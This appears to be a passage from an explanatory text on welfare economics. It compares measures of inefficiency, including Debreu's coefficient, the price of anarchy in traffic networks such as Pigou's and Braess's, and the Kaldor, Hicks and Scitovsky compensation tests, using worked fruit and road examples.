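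| Division | Person 1's apples and oranges | Person 2's apples and oranges | Coefficient with the original tastes | Coefficient if both swap fruits one for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| L | 8.5 and 8.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Person 1 prefers L and person 2 prefers K under both sets of tastes, but the order of the scores changes. The reversal makes sense because lopsided bundles waste nothing if people don't care which fruit they get. The comparison uses only each person's indifference curves through their own bundles, so the coefficient satisfies weak independence as long as the resources are fixed.

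As with Pazner's ray, a change in resources can reverse the order of two allocations. For example, Ann eats only apples, Bob eats only oranges, and there are 10 of each fruit. Giving Ann 8 apples and Bob 4 oranges scores 0.8, while giving Ann 5 apples and Bob 7 oranges scores 0.7. With 20 apples instead of 10, the same allocations score 0.4 and 0.7.

Calculating Debreu's coefficient requires everyone's indifference curves, which ten Raa calls a "prohibitive data requirement". To avoid this, ten Raa's "tight" coefficient counts a bundle as better only if everyone who prefers more to less would agree. It then depends only on total consumption, not on who consumes what. In the first example, people consume all 10 apples and all 10 oranges, so the tight coefficient is 1. It detects idle resources and wasteful production but not goods going to the wrong people, so it never shows more waste than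 Debreu's coefficient and often shows less.

### Chambers and Miller's axioms

Chambers and Miller (2014), in *Inefficiency Measurement*, derive the coefficient from axioms. They don't assume that efficiency is a number. They start from comparisons of the form "this firm is at least as efficient as that one" and require the following, which an earlier version, *Inefficiency* (2011), explains in plain terms:

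- *Scale invariance*: the units in which we measure each good make no difference.
- *Symmetry*: the names of the goods make no difference.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if the technology clearly improves and a firm's inputs and outputs stay the same, its efficiency falls.
- *Choice consistency* and *planning consistency*: these govern how to judge a firm that has access to several technologies.

Debreu's coefficient is simple to apply when there are several technologies. Suppose a bakery could make its bread with 80% of its inputs using one oven, or with 70% using another. If it can choose between the ovens, its coefficient is 0.7, because it could have used the better one. If it must order its inputs before it knows which oven will work, it needs enough for either, so its coefficient is 0.8.

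Only the order given by Debreu's coefficient meets all these axioms. The axioms don't determine the numbers, since squaring every coefficient would turn 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.64 and 0.36 without changing the order. If continuity replaces symmetry, a family of "path-based" measures meets the axioms. Such a measure need not reduce all inputs in the same proportion. For example, it could cut fuel faster than labour, which may suit someone who thinks wasting fuel is worse than wasting labour.

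Strong monotonicity explains why the score fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in the fruit example. A bakery that ignores a better oven becomes less efficient even though it bakes as much bread as before with the same inputs. This requirement is sensible for judging the bakery's manager, but it means we can't use the score to judge whether the bakery's customers are better off.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists usually measure inefficiency in games by the *price of anarchy*, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. An *equilibrium* is an outcome in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

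The simplest example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, and Roughgarden works through it in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Games and Mechanisms*. Drivers can take either of two roads. One always takes an hour. The other takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. If anyone were on the first road, the second would take less than an hour and they would switch, so in equilibrium everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it. The average time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take an hour and the others half an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75 = 4/3.

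Now suppose that all drivers must first cross a bridge, which always takes an hour. This doesn't change how anyone ranks the outcomes, so everyone still takes the second road. The equilibrium takes 2 hours and the best outcome averages 1.75, so the price of anarchy falls to 8/7, or about 1.14. Everyone's journey is an hour longer, but the measure shows less inefficiency. The difference between the two averages is still 15 minutes. (FLAW, which uses differences and rescales them, would not change either.)

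As with Ruth and Tom's total utility, the ratio is meaningful only if its zero point is. If we counted the net benefits of the original journey instead of its travel time, the equilibrium would achieve 29% of the best possible total when arriving is worth 1.1 hours to each driver, and 97% when it is worth 10 hours. An auction has a more natural zero, because a bidder who doesn't win gets nothing. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Gonczarowski and Segev cite a 2023 proof by Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu that, if the bidders' values are independent, the winner's expected value for the item in equilibrium is at least 86% of the expected highest value among the bidders.

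As in the earlier test with two drivers, removing an unused option can change the ratio. Closing Pigou's first road, which nobody uses in equilibrium, lowers the ratio from 4/3 to 1.

Adding a road can make everyone worse off. In a network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, drivers have two routes. Each has a road that takes 1 hour and a road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, but the two routes have these roads in opposite orders. Half the drivers use each route, and every journey takes 1.5 hours. If a new link lets drivers go instantly from one x-hour road to the other, they all do so, and every journey takes 2 hours. The price of anarchy rises from 1 to 4/3, so this time the ratio worsens when drivers become worse off.

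Legrand and Touati (2007) prove in *How to measure efficiency?* that no rule for choosing outcomes can guarantee that new options never harm anyone. If the only available outcome gives two people utilities of (0, 1), the rule must choose it, and the same is true of (1, 0). When both outcomes and all the points on the line between them are available, the rule would have to give both people 1 to avoid harming either, and no such outcome exists. A rule can, however, prevent new options from harming everybody at once, as they do in Braess's network.

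**Bounds for whole networks.** Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved the 4/3 limit on driving time for every network where travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. A short proof of a weaker bound, 2, starts with the area under each road's graph of travel time against traffic, up to the actual traffic.

1. Equilibrium traffic minimises the sum of these areas over all the roads.
2. The total time that drivers spend on a road is its traffic multiplied by its travel time. On the graph this is a rectangle, which is at least as large as the area under the line and at most twice as large.
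3. So the total time in equilibrium is at most twice the sum of its areas. That sum is no larger than the sum for the best outcome, which is no larger than the best outcome's total time.

The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high if travel times rise more steeply. If Pigou's second road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it in equilibrium and spends an hour on it, but the best average time is only 0.28 hours, so the ratio is about 3.5. Roughgarden reports that for any family of travel-time functions, a two-road network like Pigou's is already the worst case. A more complicated network therefore doesn't raise the worst-case ratio, and an analyst who wants a bound mainly needs to know how sharply congestion builds up.

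Legrand and Touati object that an outcome on the Pareto frontier can have a very high price of anarchy. Suppose three users share a computer network and can have any speeds u₁, u₂ and u₃ with u₁/100 + u₂ + u₃ ≤ 1. All the outcomes below are on the Pareto frontier.

| Outcome | Speeds | Total | Highest total divided by this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Highest product (Nash's solution) | 33.3, 0.33, 0.33 | 34 | 2.9 |
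| Highest minimum | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 67 |

They conclude that a measure of inefficiency should use the distance to the whole frontier, not to one point on it. For each outcome on the frontier, they take the largest factor by which anyone's utility differs from its actual level. Their measure is the smallest of these factors. It equals 1 for every outcome in the table, and would equal 2 if all three users got half the speeds in the second row.

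The objection is strongest when the units are arbitrary. If we measured the first user's speed in units a hundred times larger, every outcome in the table would have a total of 1 and a price of anarchy of 1. When the units are comparable, a high ratio for an outcome on the Pareto frontier can reflect a real loss. If one driver has a road alone and everybody else shares the other, and the outcome is undominated, Legrand and Touati's measure would give it a perfect score.

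### Compensation tests

Most questions of economic policy involve some people gaining money and others losing it, so they can't be settled by measuring waste in minutes or in a fixed stock of goods. In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports and so kept landlords' incomes high. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the repeal a net gain only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that this was unnecessary, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

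In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) welcomed this approach. He compared judging an economy by everyone's satisfaction to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Averaging the readings requires weights, and equal weights are only one choice. The test now named after Hicks reverses Kaldor's: a change is an improvement if the people who would lose from it could not make everyone better off by paying the others to forgo it.

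To apply either test, we need to know what each policy could give people after redistribution. Suppose Ann values an orange at 0.6 of an apple, and Bob values an apple at 0.6 of an orange. Policy x produces 2.5 apples and 4.5 oranges, and policy y produces 4.5 apples and 2.5 oranges.

| Policy | Ann gets | Bob gets | Utilities | Utilities if Ann got all the apples and Bob all the oranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
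| x | 2.5 apples, 2.5 oranges | 2 oranges | (4, 2) | (2.5, 4.5) |
| y | 2 apples | 2.5 apples, 2.5 oranges | (2, 4) | (4.5, 2.5) |

If society moved from y to x, Ann would gain and could compensate Bob by giving him her oranges. Both would then be better off than under y, with (2.5, 4.5) against (2, 4), so x is better than y by Kaldor's test. But y is also better than x by the same test, because redistributing y's fruit gives (4.5, 2.5), which is better for both than (4, 2). Tibor Scitovsky pointed out this kind of reversal in 1941. It arises because each policy mostly produces the fruit that the person it favours likes less, so that person can compensate the other while giving up little of what they value.

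The tests also violate Arrow's independence and stability under removal because they depend on the redistributed outcomes. If redistributing x's fruit became impossible, x would no longer beat y, although y would still beat x.

### Scitovsky's double test

Scitovsky proposed that x be better than y only if it passes both tests: redistributing x could make everyone better off than under y, and redistributing y could not make everyone better off than under x. This leaves the two fruit policies unranked, so no two policies can each be better than the other. But William Gorman showed in 1955 that longer cycles remain. Here is one with four policies, using Ann and Bob's tastes:

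| Policy | Apples | Oranges | Who gets all the fruit | Value of all the fruit to Ann | Value of all the fruit to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Bob | 6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Bob | 5.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | Ann | 5.36 | 6.16 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | Ann | 5.84 | 5.04 |

- Policy 2 beats policy 1, because Bob gets everything under both and values policy 2's fruit more. He could give Ann a little and still be better off.
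- Policy 3 beats policy 2, because it produces more of both fruits.
- Policy 4 beats policy 3, because Ann gets everything under both and values policy 4's fruit more.
- Policy 1 beats policy 4, because it produces more of both fruits.

In all four comparisons, no redistribution under the losing policy could beat the winning one, so each comparison passes the double test. An analyst who compared the policies one pair at a time could recommend three changes in a row, and then a fourth that returns to the original policy.

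The double test can also fail to rank one option above another when everyone prefers it. Suppose a harvest of 10 apples and 10 oranges goes to the wrong people, with Ann getting all the oranges and Bob all the apples, and each has a utility of 6. A smaller harvest of 7 apples and 7 oranges, with the apples going to Ann and the oranges to Bob, gives each a utility of 7, so both prefer it. But redistributing the larger harvest would give them 10 each, so the double test doesn't rank the smaller one above it, which violates weak Pareto. Kaldor's test ranks each harvest above the other. An analyst who uses either test should therefore first check whether everyone prefers the same option.

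### Adding up gains in money

Cost–benefit analysts usually add up everyone's gains and losses in money rather than work out what redistribution could achieve. A person's *compensating variation* is the change in their money-metric utility at the prices after the reform. It equals the most they would pay to keep the reform or, if they lose, minus the least they would accept as compensation. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive total doesn't mean the winners could compensate the losers.

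Suppose there are 10 apples and 10 oranges. In division I, Ann has all the apples and 5 oranges, and Bob has the other 5 oranges. In division II, Bob has all the oranges and 5 apples, and Ann has the other 5 apples. Ann's utility is 13 in division I and 5 in division II, and Bob's is 5 in division I and 13 in division II. Both divisions are undominated, so whoever gains from a move between them could not compensate the other and still be better off.

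Market prices depend on who has the money. In division I, Ann eats both fruits, so an apple costs £1 and an orange £0.60, in line with her tastes. In division II the prices are reversed. Moving from I to II lowers Ann's utility by 8. At the prices in II, she could make that up with 8 apples at £0.60 each, so she loses £4.80. Bob's utility rises by 8, which is worth 8 oranges at £1 each, or £8, so the total gain is £3.20. Moving back from II to I also gives a gain of £3.20 at the prices in I.

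This result holds beyond the example. In a move between two undominated divisions of the same goods, the new bundles together cost what all the goods are worth at the new prices. Keeping everyone as well off as before can't cost more than that, because the old bundles contain the same goods in total. It usually costs less, because people could choose cheaper bundles that they like as much. The total compensating variation is therefore never negative in either direction. Valuing both divisions at the same fixed prices avoids the contradiction, since a gain in one direction is then an equal loss in the other. With both fruits at £1, both divisions are worth £18.

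### Whether anyone pays the compensation

If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and needs no special test. If they don't, the possibility of compensation doesn't make the losers better off. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that Pareto, whom some writers credit with an early version of the Kaldor and Hicks tests, argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if it actually takes place.

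The tests are still influential. In a 2012 survey, none of the economists on a University of Chicago panel disagreed that free trade improves efficiency and that its long-run gains exceed any losses. Glick and Lozada, who cite the survey, object that the welfare theory behind this view ignores distribution. Their objection holds against the claim that free trade raises welfare, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the winners could compensate the losers.

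Even that claim assumes that moving money between people costs nothing. Governments redistribute mainly through taxes and benefits, which affect how much people work and earn. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren 2020) includes this cost in the test. By making the tax schedule less progressive, the American government could turn $1 of gains to the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 of gains to the rich. A measure of efficiency should therefore give gains to the poor 1.5 to 2 times as much weight. With these weights, American economic growth is 15–20% lower than growth measured by GDP, because inequality has risen. The weights reflect the cost of redistribution under the existing tax system, not a judgement that the poor deserve more.

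### Lower inefficiency and higher welfare

An inefficiency score shows how close an outcome comes to the best that was possible. Welfare also depends on how good that best was. The fruit and traffic examples separate the two:

| Case | Best possible | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each fruit | 10 of each | 0.8 | As good as 8 of each |
| 20 of each fruit | 20 of each | 0.6 | As good as 12 of each |
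| Pigou's roads | 0.75 hours | 4/3 | 1 hour |
| Pigou's roads and the bridge | 1.75 hours | 8/7 | 2 hours |

In every row, the outcome equals the best possible result times the score. More fruit raised welfare because the supply doubled while the share put to good use fell by only a quarter. The bridge made everyone worse off because the best possible time rose by more than the ratio fell.

ten Raa uses a similar split for whole economies. *Total factor productivity* is the value of what people consume divided by the value of the resources available. If doubling all inputs doubles output, its growth rate equals the rate of technical progress plus the growth rate of the tight coefficient. Suppose better technology adds 3% in a year, but firms are slow to adopt it and the coefficient falls by 1%. Productivity then rises by 2%, although the economy has become less efficient. A statistical office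 that published only the coefficient would be reporting a decline in a year when each unit of resources provided more consumption.

Holding the best possible result fixed removes this problem, but the score can still improve when someone becomes worse off. In the case with 10 of each fruit, giving everything to one person raises Debreu's coefficient from 0.8 to 1 and leaves the other with nothing.
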